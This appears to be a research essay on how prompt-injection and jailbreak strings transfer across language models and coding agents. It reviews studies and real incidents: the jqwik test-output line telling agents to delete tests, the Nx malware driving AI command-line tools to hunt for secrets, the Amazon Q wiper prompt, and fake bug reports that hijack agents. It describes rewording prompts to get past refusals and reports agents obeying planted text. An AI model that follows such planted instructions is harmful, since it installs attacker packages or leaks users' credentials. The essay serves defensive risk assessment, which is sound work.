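In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) looked for a general rule for when jailbreaks transfer between models. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and sampled ten answers to each prompt from each model. They measured how similar the models were using 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that a model represented most similarly, and they counted two models as similar if their lists overlapped a lot.

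A jailbreak that worked strongly on one model was more likely to work on another if the two were similar. No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so low similarity is a poor reason to rule out a shared weakness.

The researchers then made models more similar and checked whether transfer improved. They trained one model to imitate another, using only the second model's answers to 52,000 harmless requests. In the pair that changed most, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. In all three pairs, jailbreaks from the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated. This is better evidence than a correlation, although the training may have changed more than the internal representations. Imitation may also explain part of the 2023 result, because Vicuna's developers had trained it on users' conversations with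 ChatGPT.

Angell and colleagues judged success by the best of ten answers, so their results don't show what share of instances a string would affect.

Models built from the same base are an important case because many companies adapt an open model instead of training their own. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that the internal representations of Llama 2 7B Chat predicted with about 75% accuracy whether a jailbreak would work on a model fine-tuned from it.

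### Why jailbreak results may not apply to planted strings

A jailbreak has to overcome a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, found that a nonsense string's effect on refusal explains much of whether it transfers to other models. They measured the average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, called the "refusal direction". They then made 10,000 strings for each of four open models. Strings that pushed activity strongly away from the refusal direction transferred best.

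A planted string often has no refusal to overcome, because the action it requests, such as installing a package, is harmless when the user asks for it. The model goes wrong by following an instruction from somebody else. A model could therefore be hard to jailbreak and still easy to hijack. A planted string also has to make the model produce a working command, not just text as a jailbreak does.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tests two jailbreak methods, adapted to planted text, on 80 combinations of user task and attacker's goal in AgentDojo. On Qwen3 4B, strings from the nonsense-token search succeeded 24.1% of the time, and readable text that another model wrote and revised succeeded 45.2% of the time. Strings made on small open models didn't transfer to GPT-5.

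Strings tuned on many tasks also worked on new tasks with the same model. Hofer and colleagues attribute this to the agent's context, which already contains the tool names and formats the attack needs, so the string only has to redirect the model. But a string's success across many tasks on one model is a poor predictor of whether it will work on another vendor's model.

### Rule-file text tuned on one agent

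Readable text can transfer much better when it resembles project guidance. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* describes PackHallu, an attack that adds text to a rule file so that agents replace a real Python package with the attacker's lookalike. The researchers tuned the text on OpenHands, an open-source agent, running Qwen3-Coder 30B. They then tried it on other agents, changing only the package names when they targeted a different package.

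The syntactic attack success rate (SASR) measures how often the agent's code imports the attacker's package in tasks where it would normally import the real one. The deployable attack success rate (DASR) is limited to tasks where the agent's normal code would also run correctly, and measures how often the altered code runs and calls the attacker's package.

| What differed from the tuning setup | SASR | DASR |
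|---|---|---|
| Nothing (average of five models, each with its own tuned text) | 79.29% | 67.68% |
| Agent software | 71.55% | 62.99% |
| Model (average calculated from the individual results) | 78% | 70% |
| Agent software and model | 74.81% | 65.38% |
| Tasks, now from a data-science collection | 53.33% | 45.00% |
| Tasks, now changes across several files of a real project | 18.60% | 16.28% |

The 71.55% is the average for five other agents running the same model, so it measures the effect of changing only the agent software. Results varied widely between these agents. With NumPy as the target package, the attack's SASR was 95% in Aider and 16% in OpenCode. The 25 individual results average 75.5%, slightly more than the reported figure, perhaps because the researchers gave some packages more weight.

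The drop in the last row matters most for repositories because the agent had to edit existing projects, whereas in the other tests it wrote a new file. The researchers think the rate fell because the planted text made up a smaller share of what the model read. The type of task might also explain the drop, because an agent editing existing code has less reason to choose a package. There were only 43 such tasks, and they involved different packages. Even so, 18.60% is a better starting point than 71.55% for estimating the risk to an agent maintaining a large project.

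More capable models followed the planted text more often when the software stayed the same. The attack's SASR ranged from 23% to 50% across packages on Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, but was above 89% for every package on Qwen3 235B. The researchers attribute this to stronger models following rule files more faithfully. This supports the idea that training to follow instructions creates a shared weakness, although the SASR on GPT-5.5 ranged from 39% for NumPy to 98% for pandas, another data package.

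Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant agent, with an SASR of 31% to 59%, but the string carried over to it more often than those rates suggest. In the detailed records of 87 NumPy tasks, the attack succeeded in 27. In another 33, the agent first imported the attacker's package but returned to NumPy when the import failed because the package wasn't installed. The agent therefore initially followed the planted text in 60 tasks, or 69%. The attack might have succeeded much more often on a machine with the package already installed.

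Nonsense strings did badly here too, even though the researchers let the search use the target model's internals. Their SASR didn't exceed 28% for any combination of package and model. In one comparison, a nonsense string and a readable one received the same share of the model's attention, a measure of how heavily it weighs each part of its input. The readable string's SASR was 55% and the nonsense string's was 22.5%, so drawing the model's attention wasn't enough to make a string effective.

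Text that looks like guidance is also hard to filter out. A detector built on GPT-5 missed 20% of the malicious rule files and wrongly flagged 34% of the harmless ones, because ordinary rule files also consist of instructions.

### Strings tied to one agent's format

An earlier attack on coding agents shows how easily transfer can fail. In *QueryIPI*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2025) planted text in tool descriptions, which tell an agent what an outside tool does. These descriptions aren't repository files, but the software also loads them regardless of the user's task. The researchers built imitations of five coding agents from leaked system prompts, ran them on Claude Sonnet 4, and tuned the text to make each agent run a malicious command.

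The attack succeeded in 87% of tests on the imitations and about 50% on the real products. When the researchers put GPT-5, Grok 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro into the imitations, the average success rate fell to 26%. On the imitation of Cline, the same descriptions worked in 95% of tests with GPT-5 and 14% with Grok 4.

For Copilot, the success rate fell from 85% to 1% or less on all three new models. Xie and colleagues attribute the drop to Copilot's format, which put all the tool descriptions on a single line. They think the tuned text depended on how Claude processed that line, and that other models process it differently. Models also use different markers to separate the user's messages from tool output, so a string that imitates one model's markers may be meaningless to another.

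Whether a string carries over also depends on the wording of the system prompt. In a version of the attack that was weaker in other ways, text tuned without the system prompt succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 70% when the attacker had it. Tuning with related prompts already published online worked just as well, at 71%. Products with similar system prompts may therefore share weaknesses even if their vendors never publish the exact text.

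*INFUSE* (2026) estimates less transfer between agents than PackHallu does. It tested whether attacks that had worked on Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple agent that does everything through a command line, also worked on Claude Code and Codex. The model, task and attack stayed the same, but only 102 of 456 attacks (22.4%) succeeded again. Some of the failures probably had nothing to do with the change of agent, because attacks chosen for succeeding once usually succeed less often when repeated. Repeating them on Mini-SWE-Agent would show how much of the drop the change of agent caused.

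### Why strings from robust models travel further

Gray Swan found that strings that broke robust models worked widely, but strings from weak models rarely worked on robust ones. Any explanation also has to account for this asymmetry. Dziemian and colleagues found that almost every target was more vulnerable to strings from more robust sources, so weak targets giving way to more strings can't be the whole explanation.

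Web agents show the same pattern. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), attacks that succeeded on GPT-5 also succeeded on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that succeeded on DeepSeek-R1. The paper's explanation is that injections that break the strongest model generally also break weaker ones.

In the simplest version of this idea, a string works whenever its strength exceeds the target's resistance. Every string that worked on Opus 4.5 should then work on every less resistant model, but only 44% to 81% did, depending on the model. Chance could account for much of the gap, since the strings were only known to succeed at least half the time when rerun on Opus 4.5 itself. The rest would come from features of particular models.

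Similarity between two models' representations can't by itself explain the asymmetry, because model A is exactly as similar to model B as B is to A. Angell and colleagues also averaged the two directions of transfer, which hides any difference between them. Their other predictor, a jailbreak's strength on its source model, explains little here, because strings from Opus repeated about as often as strings from weaker models but carried over better.

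Differences in safety training better explain which strings carry over. If a developer has trained a model to resist common attacks, most strings developed on a model without that training will fail on it, while any string that works on the trained model will probably also work on models without the training. Some of this protection seems specific to a vendor. In *ContextualJailbreak*, 40 jailbreaks tuned on an open model transferred at high rates to some other companies' models, but only seven produced highly harmful answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and six from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

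PackHallu shows that a string tuned on a weaker model can also work on a stronger one. Its text was tuned on a 30-billion-parameter model and worked on GPT-5.5, most likely because GPT-5.5 treated it as legitimate guidance. Resistance to obvious attacks doesn't help if the model fails to recognise the text as an attack, and better instruction-following then makes it more likely to comply. Friendly Fire also fits this explanation, because its planted files looked like part of a security test.

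However, the evidence that ordinary-looking text transfers best is mixed. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) studied hidden text in scientific papers that asked AI reviewers for higher scores. It concludes that blunt commands are specific to one model and that role-play transfers more widely. Consistent with this, blunt commands developed on DeepSeek raised GPT-5's scores by only 0.15 points. But the text developed on GPT-5 was also mostly blunt commands, and it raised scores by more than two points on GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini. The model used to develop the text may have mattered more than the text's style. Gray Swan's most widely successful group of strings, which presented the conversation as a simulation, didn't look much like ordinary work either.

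### Judging an agent that nobody has tested

An assessor should assume that a readable string that has hijacked a robust model also threatens untested weaker models, especially if the string resembles routine project guidance and sits in a file the agent loads automatically. It is also reasonable to assume that the string threatens models fine-tuned from the same base. A nonsense string probably threatens mainly the model it was made for and that model's close relatives.

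A shared brand or model family is weaker evidence that a string will carry over. *Heads of Security* (2026) reports that 100 injections from an attacker trained against GPT-OSS-20B succeeded 75% of the time when replayed on GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model in the same family, and 91% of the time on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

*Heads of Security* points out that an agent that resists strings developed on other models may still be vulnerable to an attacker who tunes a string against that agent. Testing with strings from other models may be enough to judge whether one known string in one repository threatens a company's developers, provided the test includes that string and uses the developers' agent, settings and usual tasks.

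That test still has to use the whole repository, because a long context may make the string less effective. It also has to record attempts that failed for accidental reasons, such as a missing package, since those failures might not happen on another machine.

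## What happened when real strings met many agents

In 2025 and 2026, three software releases carried instructions for AI agents to developers' machines, and a security company sent similar instructions to many companies' agents as a test. These cases help check the laboratory results because real users had chosen the agents, tasks and settings. But the records are much less complete, and only one of the three releases, version 1.10.0 of the Java testing library jqwik, contained a planted string in the strict sense.

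### jqwik and the missing deletions

Johannes Link, who maintains jqwik and objects to generative AI, published version 1.10.0 on 25 May 2026. During test runs, this version printed a line telling coding agents to disregard their earlier instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code. It then printed control characters that erase the line on an interactive terminal, so a developer watching would see nothing unusual, but an agent that captured the raw output would receive the whole line.

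The Java developer Ramon Batllet noticed the line in his build logs two days later, after an automated service had updated the library. According to Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026), he decompiled the library to find the code responsible, then reported it to both jqwik and Anthropic. He had been using Claude Code with Opus 4.7, which flagged the line the first time it ran the tests, left the files alone and traced the text to the library. It also saved a note so that later sessions on the project would recognise the line. Those sessions would be poor repeat tests because they would start with a warning that a fresh instance doesn't have.

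Snyk describes only this one encounter with a named agent. By the same calculation as for repeated runs, one run without a hijack is compatible with a true attack success rate as high as 95%. The refusal is easy to believe, however, because Opus 4.7 also ignored all the credential-theft and dishonest-review attacks that Isbarov and colleagues tried on it in Claude Code.

Claims that other agents obeyed are common. The blog Herm-an's Workshop (2026) states that the bots complied, and The Executive Brief's *Jqwik’s May 25 stdout order wiped bot-made tests* makes the same claim in its headline. TechSpot quotes HD Moore, head of the security company runZero, as saying that the release "likely" deleted tests written by users, but he gives no example. Someone also opened an issue on the jqwik repository, claiming in the title that embedded malware had destroyed months of work.

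No documented deletion appears to support these claims. A good report would name the agent and include its transcript, or point to the commit that deleted the tests. The issue title might refer to a real loss, or it might be a joke or a protest. Snyk's answer to whether the attack worked is "mostly no", based on the reports available in early June.

The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that the string seldom worked. Missing tests are fairly easy to notice, and a developer who had lost some would have had good reason to join a public argument in which many people were already angry with Link. If hundreds of agents had obeyed, a few detailed reports should have appeared. But some deletions could have gone unreported, because an agent might have deleted files in a temporary copy on a build server, or a developer might have restored the files from version control and not mentioned it.

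The number of agents that received the string is unknown. The published accounts don't count the projects that installed version 1.10.0, and only some would have had an agent run their tests. Snyk names Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot's agent mode as the kinds of tool that read such output, but doesn't say how many did. It also reports that the release notes didn't mention the line at first, which Link disputes. An early warning might have led some people who use agents to avoid the update.

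Link released version 1.10.1 within about a week of the first version. The new line tells agents not to use the library and to ignore its test results, and it stays visible on the terminal unless a user hides it. jqwik's user guide now says the project isn't meant for AI coding agents. Projects that had pinned their dependency to 1.10.0 would keep printing the original line until somebody changed the version.

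The milder instruction might even be more effective. An agent that would never delete a user's tests might still agree to ignore their results, and the user would be less likely to notice. This is speculation, but it fits the experiments by Gadgil and colleagues, in which newer models refused a blatant key theft but usually followed a routine-looking package instruction.

### One prompt passed to three vendors' tools

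The compromise of Nx, a widely used JavaScript build tool, provides much better data. In August 2025 an attacker stole a token for publishing Nx packages, then released malicious versions on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025), in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, put Nx's downloads at 4.6 million a week. They report that the first malicious version appeared at 22:32 UTC on 26 August and that npm removed the packages at 02:44 the next morning, a little over four hours later.

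Most of the malware was ordinary code that collected passwords and access tokens. It also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the tool with a setting meant to skip permission requests and prompted it to list files that might be sensitive. The ordinary code then read the listed files and uploaded them to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account.

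The prompt reached the model as if the user had typed it, so this wasn't indirect prompt injection, in which a model mistakes outside text for an instruction. The model only had to decide whether its apparent user was asking for something harmful, so the refusals are closer to jailbreak resistance than to resistance to a planted string. Still, very few other cases involve the same prompts running on many real machines with tools from three vendors.

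The malware also uploaded the AI tools' output along with the stolen data. Investigators could therefore see refusals and failed searches, which would normally leave no public trace. The security company Wiz collected the uploads of more than a thousand of the 1,700 or so known victims, and about half of the victims had at least one of the three tools. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* gives these results by tool:

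| Tool | Who had it | Refusals | Other common failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Most victims with any tool | Almost a quarter of interactions | No credit, login problems, a permission setting that still needed approval |
| Gemini | Roughly 15% | Less often than Claude | Almost a quarter of interactions stopped by limits on which folders it could use |
| Amazon Q | About 5% | Similar to Claude | Not given separately |

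Amazon Q runs on Claude models, which probably explains why its refusals were similar to Claude's. An organisation that uses both products may therefore find that they share the same weaknesses, even though they come from different vendors.

Refusal counts leave out the many runs in which the tool agreed to search but looked only in Nx's own folder, so the malware uploaded 14 or 15 harmless Nx files. The attack as a whole leaked more than 2,000 verified secrets, most of them through the malware's ordinary code. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the roughly 20,000 files that the AI tools had helped to steal.

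Wiz concludes that the AI tools succeeded in stealing data in under a quarter of cases, but it doesn't define a case. The malware uploaded files listed by AI tools from 225 users, out of a sample of more than a thousand. That is also a little under a quarter, so the denominator is probably all the victims in the sample, including the half who had no AI tool. Among victims who had one, the share would then be up to about 45%.

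### How changes of wording affected Claude and Gemini

The attacker kept rewriting the prompt during the attack. In *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, McCarty (2025) examined 11 of the 19 malicious package versions and found four wordings of the prompt, all published within about two hours. The attacker first named cryptocurrency wallets and key files, then described the search as an authorised security test, then asked for a general file search, and finally narrowed that search to configuration files on Linux.

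McCarty, who heads research at the security company Safety, then ran all four wordings through Claude and Gemini on a Mac, with permission checks switched off. His summary gives these success rates:

| Wording | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Wallets and key files | 0% | 100% |
| Authorised security test | 100% | 50% |
| General file search | 20% | 0% |
| Configuration files on Linux | 50% | 50% |

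In the first row, Claude refused every time and Gemini complied every time, so a result from one vendor's tool can be a poor predictor of another's. An hour and a half later, the attacker released a wording that worked on Claude in these tests but only sometimes on Gemini, and no wording worked every time on both.

The percentages are based on very few runs. The 20% is two successes in ten, which is compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 51%. For Gemini with the second wording, McCarty describes only two runs, one of which worked. With the fourth wording, Gemini wrote the requested list in two of five repeat runs and then reported that it couldn't write there, so the 50% is too high, or at least approximate. He didn't test Amazon Q.

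Some of Gemini's failures also depended on the test setup. McCarty started the tools in an empty folder, so Gemini found nothing when it searched only there. He points out that many real victims were running Nx through a code editor extension, where the same search would have covered their own project and probably found any passwords in it. The search would not have reached the rest of the machine.

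McCarty's results are hard to reconcile with what happened on victims' machines. Wiz reports that mentioning penetration testing (an authorised attempt to break into a system) caused refusals, but Claude complied with that wording in McCarty's tests. Claude always refused the first wording in his tests, which he found in seven of the 11 packages he examined. If Claude had refused it as consistently for victims, the overall refusal rate would probably have been well above a quarter, unless most victims had installed later versions.

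The model versions may have differed, and Anthropic may have changed its safeguards between the attack and the tests. The malware's code also changed. Gooding and colleagues found that some versions allowed ten times as much running time and output, which would have let a slow tool finish its search. So a version's success or failure can't be attributed entirely to the wording of its prompt.

The wide range in McCarty's table, however, makes Wiz's average harder to interpret. As with Gray Swan's rerun rates, the average may hide large differences between wordings. If Claude nearly always refused one wording and nearly always accepted the others, the people who received the same wording would have been nearly all safe or nearly all vulnerable. Wiz had enough uploads to check this but did not publish the refusal rate for each wording.

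### The Amazon Q extension

A month before the Nx attack, an intruder inserted a more destructive prompt into the Amazon Q extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) describes code that would start Amazon's command-line agent and ask it to wipe the machine and the user's cloud resources.

No model appears to have received the prompt. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) confirms that the code went out in version 1.84.0 but states that a syntax error prevented it from running. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, had an interest in finding that no customer had suffered harm, but other people can check for the error in copies of the extension that still contain the faulty code.

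The incident therefore provides no evidence about whether Amazon Q would have obeyed the prompt, but it shows that an outsider could get one into a vendor's official release. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) dates that release to 17 July, and AWS announced a replacement on 23 July, so the faulty version was available for at most about six days. SC Media's figure of more than 964,000 installations covers the extension's whole history, so it greatly overstates how many people could have received this version.

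### Fake error reports sent to real companies

In June 2026, the security company Tenet tested another way to get one kind of text to many agents. Websites often use the service Sentry to collect reports of software errors. The key needed to submit a report is visible in the website's public code, so anyone can send a false one. When a developer asks an agent to investigate recent errors, the agent retrieves the false report and may treat a malicious command in it as the recommended fix.

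Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) uses the term "Agentjacking" for hijacking a coding agent with a fake bug report. The company found 2,388 organisations with exposed keys and reports that more than 100 agents acted on its injected errors in controlled testing. It names Claude Code and Cursor among the agents that follow instructions planted in such errors. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, the injected command installed a package that Tenet controlled.

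Agentjacking's text enters through a tool's output, as jqwik's did, and works only if the model follows it. This makes it a closer match to a planted string than the Nx attack was, even though the text isn't in a repository. The different outcomes also fit the laboratory results. Link told the agent to abandon its task and destroy files, whereas Tenet's text looked like the next step in the repair the user had requested.

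Dividing 100 by 2,388 wouldn't give a success rate. Tenet found keys belonging to 2,388 organisations, but doesn't say how many of them received a false report or how many agents read one and ignored it. The units may not match either, since Tenet counts agents and Hackread counts companies, and one company can run many agents. Callahan (2026) reports in *Agentjacking* that the attack hijacked coding agents with an 85% success rate, but that figure can't be compared with the laboratory rates without the number of runs and the settings.

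### Why incident reports don't give a success rate

People are more likely to report some outcomes than others. Let r be the share of agents that obey a string, s the chance that somebody reports a success, and f the chance that somebody reports a failure. Among the reported cases, the expected share of successes is roughly

r × s / (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

The share of public reports that describe a success equals the true success rate only when successes and failures are equally likely to be reported. Suppose 1,000 agents read a string and 100 follow it. If half of the successes become public but only one in a hundred failures does, there will be about 50 reports of success and nine of failure. The string will appear to work 85% of the time, although its true rate is 10%.

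Reports can also understate the danger. If the string steals a password without leaving a visible trace, perhaps none of the 100 victims will notice. The nine reports will then all describe agents that refused, and the string will look harmless. Deleted tests are easier to notice than a copied password, so the lack of confirmed jqwik victims is more reassuring than it would be if the string had been written to steal credentials.

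Many failed attacks go unreported, because an agent may overlook a malicious line in a long test log and finish its work without warning the user. In the poisoned repositories that Zhu and colleagues built, most attacks on bug-fixing agents failed, but the agents hardly ever raised an alert.

The Nx data largely avoid this problem because the malware recorded the tools' failures as well as their successes. But Wiz's sample leaves out Windows machines, where the malware didn't run, and machines without the GitHub tool it needed for the upload. The data support a limited comparison between vendors. On the machines in the sample, Claude refused more often than Gemini, while Gemini's folder limits stopped many searches that the model had agreed to make. The exact rates apply only to the products as they were in August 2025.

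Vendors' logs may contain the missing numbers for a planted string such as jqwik's. A vendor that keeps its agents' transcripts could search them for the exact line, then count how many instances received it and how many warned the user, ignored it or deleted files. That would give the string's real success rate across many users, tasks and settings, at least among that vendor's customers.

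## From success rates to simultaneous failures

Without counts from vendors' logs, an assessor has to estimate how many agents one string would hijack. Multiplying the number of agents that read the string by its success rate gives an average. But the same average can come from regular hijacks of a few agents or from a small chance of thousands being hijacked at once.

### Clones are not agent sessions

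The easiest number to find is often a count of clones, the copies of a repository that people or programs have downloaded. This count includes many clones that no agent ever reads, because build servers download the same project repeatedly and many people read the code themselves. It can also be lower than the number of agents that encounter the string. A developer can run dozens of agent sessions on one clone, and a library such as jqwik, which printed its string during tests, can reach agents working in other people's repositories.

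Suppose, hypothetically, that a project has 100,000 clones in a month and developers open 20% of them with an agent. The string reaches the model in 60% of those cases, and the model complies in 10% of the cases where it does. Then

100,000 × 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.10 = 1,200 hijacks

This counts one session per clone and assumes the agent software allows every action. If permission rules blocked half the actions, 600 hijacks would remain.

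Errors in the factors multiply. If the share opened with an agent could be from 10% to 40%, the share reached from 40% to 80%, and the compliance rate from 2% to 30%, the estimate runs from 80 to 9,600. The compliance rate contributes most to that range, so the best way to narrow it is to test the actual string on the agents people use.

Surveys don't settle what share of clones an agent opens. JetBrains surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers for *AI Coding Agents* (2026) and found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly in May–July 2026 and 68% used them daily. But a developer who uses an agent every day may still clone a particular project without one. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes and Matricon, 2026) found signs of coding agents in an estimated 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects, and Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) found them on 21% of 1,805 recent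 pull requests. Many agents leave no public mark, so both GitHub figures probably understate agent use, and 20% may be too low for a project that is popular today.

The attack on the build tool Nx shows that a package can have far more downloads than victims. Nx usually gets 4.6 million downloads a week, which would be about 115,000 in the roughly four hours before the npm registry removed the malicious versions. Investigators knew of about 1,700 victims, or 1.5% of the estimated downloads. Some of the downloads would have been of older, safe versions, the malware didn't run on Windows, and some victims may have left no trace.

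A string in one project also reaches only a small fraction of all agents. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) cites more than 5 million weekly Codex users as of June 2026 and cites estimates of a similar number for Claude Code. The 12,000 exposed agents in the example would be about 0.1% of the two combined.

### Why an average of 500 can mean none or 5,000

If 10,000 instances read a string and the average success rate is 5%, the expected number of hijacks is 500. How far the actual number could be from 500 depends on what produces the 5%.

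If every string an attacker might plant works 5% of the time, each instance is like a separate toss of the same biased coin. For n instances and a success rate of m, the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is

√(n × m × (1 − m)) = √(10,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 22

The actual number would almost always be between 430 and 570.

Now suppose that one string in ten works half the time, the other nine never work, and nobody knows which kind the attacker has planted. The average success rate is still 5% (0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05), but there is now a 90% chance of no hijacks, a 10% chance of about 5,000, and almost no chance of a result near 500.

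To get the standard deviation, let p be the unknown success rate of the planted string. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, has two parts:

variance = n × E[p(1 − p)] + n² × Var(p)

E stands for the average over the strings the attacker might have planted, and Var(p) measures how much their success rates differ. The left-hand term is the variance due to chance that remains once the string is fixed, and it equals 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 250. The right-hand term is n² times Var(p). Since Var(p) = 0.1 × 0.5² − 0.05² = 0.0225, this term equals 2,250,000. The square root of the sum is about 1,500.

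Nearly all of the variance comes from not knowing the string's strength. Adding more users doesn't average it out, because they all receive the same string. If a million instances each had an independent 5% chance, the standard deviation would be about 0.4% of the expected number, but with a string of unknown strength it would still be three times the expected number.

The pairwise correlation puts this on a scale from 0, for independent instances, to 1, for instances that always share the same fate:

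correlation = Var(p) / (m × (1 − m)) = 0.0225 / 0.0475 ≈ 0.47

There is an equivalent formula that is easier to interpret. Let c be the chance that the string hijacks a second instance, given that it has hijacked a first. Then

correlation = (c − m) / (1 − m)

If one instance is hijacked, the attacker must have planted the strong string, so the chance for the next instance rises from 5% to 50%. That gives 0.45 / 0.95, which is again about 0.47. The instances fail together because the string's strength affects all of them, even though they don't communicate or influence one another.

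The table shows four cases in which 10,000 instances have the same expected 500 hijacks.

| Strings the attacker might plant | Pairwise correlation | Standard deviation | Chance of more than 2,000 hijacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All work 5% of the time | 0 | 22 | Almost none |
| Half work 10% of the time, half never | 0.05 | 500 | Almost none |
| One in ten works half the time, the rest never | 0.47 | 1,500 | 10% |
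| One in twenty always works, the rest never | 1 | 2,180 | 5% |

A tester who tried 100 different strings once each would expect five successes in every row, so that test can't distinguish frequent hijacks of a few agents from rare hijacks of many agents at once.

### What Gray Swan's reruns imply

The chance c equals the expected success rate when strings that succeeded once are rerun, so Gray Swan's replay allows a rough estimate of the correlation. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% of attempts succeeded and about half of the sampled successful strings worked again, which gives a correlation of about 0.45. Claude Opus 4.5 was far harder to hijack, but its failures were at least as closely correlated. Only 0.5% of attempts succeeded, but at least 50% of the sampled successful strings worked again, which gives a correlation of about 0.50 or more.

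These values are probably too high for real users of one repository. Some of the competition's scenarios were easier than others, which raises the correlation even when the strings are equally effective. The reruns also kept the transcript fixed, whereas real users have different tasks.

Differences between users reduce the correlation but don't make a mass failure less likely. Suppose the strong string still works on half of the agents that read it, but each agent has only a 60% chance of reading it. Among 10,000 agents that open the repository, the expected number of hijacks falls to 300 and the correlation to about 0.28. A mass failure still has a 10% chance of happening and would now hijack about 3,000 agents.

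A worse attack can also have a low correlation. An attacker who tests strings in private will discard the nine that never work and plant the strong one. For someone who knows the attacker has done this, each of the 10,000 instances has an independent 50% chance of being hijacked, so the correlation is zero and the expected number of hijacks is 5,000. An assessor should therefore report the expected number and a plausible bad case alongside the correlation.

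### Adding vendors

Now suppose the 10,000 exposed agents come from three vendors, and the same string works better on some vendors' agents than on others. The vendors' shares and success rates below are hypothetical.

| Vendor | Share of exposed agents | Success rate | Hijacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 2,000 |
| B | 30% | 20% | 600 |
| C | 20% | 5% | 100 |
| All | 100% | 27% | 2,700 |

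The string would hijack 4,000 agents if everyone used vendor A, 1,300 more than with the mix, but only 500 if everyone used vendor C. Diversity protects the population against having chosen the wrong vendor, but it allows more hijacks than if everyone had chosen the most resistant one. It is therefore a good choice only when nobody can tell in advance which vendor will resist the next string. A company can sometimes tell, because the gaps in measured transfer rates are large enough.

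The benefit disappears if the attacker puts a separate string in the repository for each vendor's agent and each string works 40% of the time. The total is then 4,000 hijacks, the same as if everyone used vendor A.

Using several vendors still has some advantage if the attacker uses a separate string for each and can't test them. Suppose each string has an independent 10% chance of hijacking about half of its vendor's agents, and otherwise hijacks none. The expected number of hijacks is 500, the same as with a single vendor. The chance that at least one string works rises from 10% to about 27%, but the chance that all three work is only one in a thousand. If only vendor A's string works, it hijacks about 2,500 agents, compared with 5,000 if every agent came from one vendor. The standard deviation of the number of hijacks falls from 1,500 to about 925. Failures would therefore be more frequent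 with a mix of vendors, but usually smaller.

A string that hijacks one vendor's model also seems somewhat more likely to hijack another's. *CounterSteer* (2026) tests two unrelated open models, gpt-oss and Qwen3-30B, with attacks that people had written against other models. Of these attacks, 62 worked on both models, far more than chance would predict, so multiplying two vendors' success rates would underestimate how often one string hijacks both. Between 90% and 97% of the successes on each model came from strings that forged the format of a conversation, for example with fake turns or fake tool calls.

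The attacks in that replay also had to get past a warning in the user's message and another in the system instructions. Removing both warnings raised the success rate from 7.0% to 25.4%, while removing only one made little difference. So agents from several vendors could become vulnerable at the same time if their developers all leave out the same simple precautions.

### How concentrated coding agents are

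Claude Code leads most current measures of coding-agent use, but the size of its lead varies. In the JetBrains survey, 39% of developers used Claude Code at work, 21% used GitHub Copilot, 16% Codex and 12% Cursor. Many developers use several tools, so these groups overlap. Claude Code was the main tool for 31%.

IT Brew's *The most popular AI coding tools right now* reports a smaller survey of 636 engineering professionals by the software company Jellyfish. That survey also puts Claude Code at 39%, but it puts Google's Gemini Code Assist at 35%. JetBrains gives a figure for only one Google product, Antigravity, at 6%, so Google's real share is hard to judge.

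Spending is more concentrated. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates that Claude Code and Codex together take 70% of companies' spending on AI coding tools (Rojas, 2026, *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*). Spending may reflect the number of sessions better than a survey does, because it gives heavy users more weight.

Amplifying reports the most extreme figure, attributing 83% of the agent output it can see on public GitHub to Claude Code. Much of this lead comes from how the tools label their work. Claude Code signs its commits by default, while the command-line version of Codex leaves no public mark. Amplifying also counts every commit for Claude Code but only pull requests for Codex. In its all-time count of pull requests alone, Codex leads with 5.1 million to Claude Code's 4.2 million.

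A product's share can also differ from its model's share, so an exposure estimate has to include both. IT Brew notes that Copilot lets users choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so a Copilot user and a Claude Code user may be running the same model.

Market-wide shares may be wrong for a particular project. Amplifying finds that Claude Code leads overall, but the Copilot agent leads on Microsoft's .NET framework, with 44.2% of its sample. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) examined 2,807 repositories that had received pull requests from agents between December 2024 and July 2025. Only 8.3% had received them from two or more of the five agents it tracked. Chance explains some of this uniformity, because many of the repositories had few such pull requests. The data also exclude agents that people use only on their own machines. Still, the agents used on one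 project may be much less varied than those in the market as a whole.

Shares also go out of date quickly. According to JetBrains, Codex's share of developers rose from 3% in January 2026 to 16% by the middle of the year, and Claude Code's rose from 18% to 39%. An exposure estimate that uses last year's shares could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

### The monoculture argument

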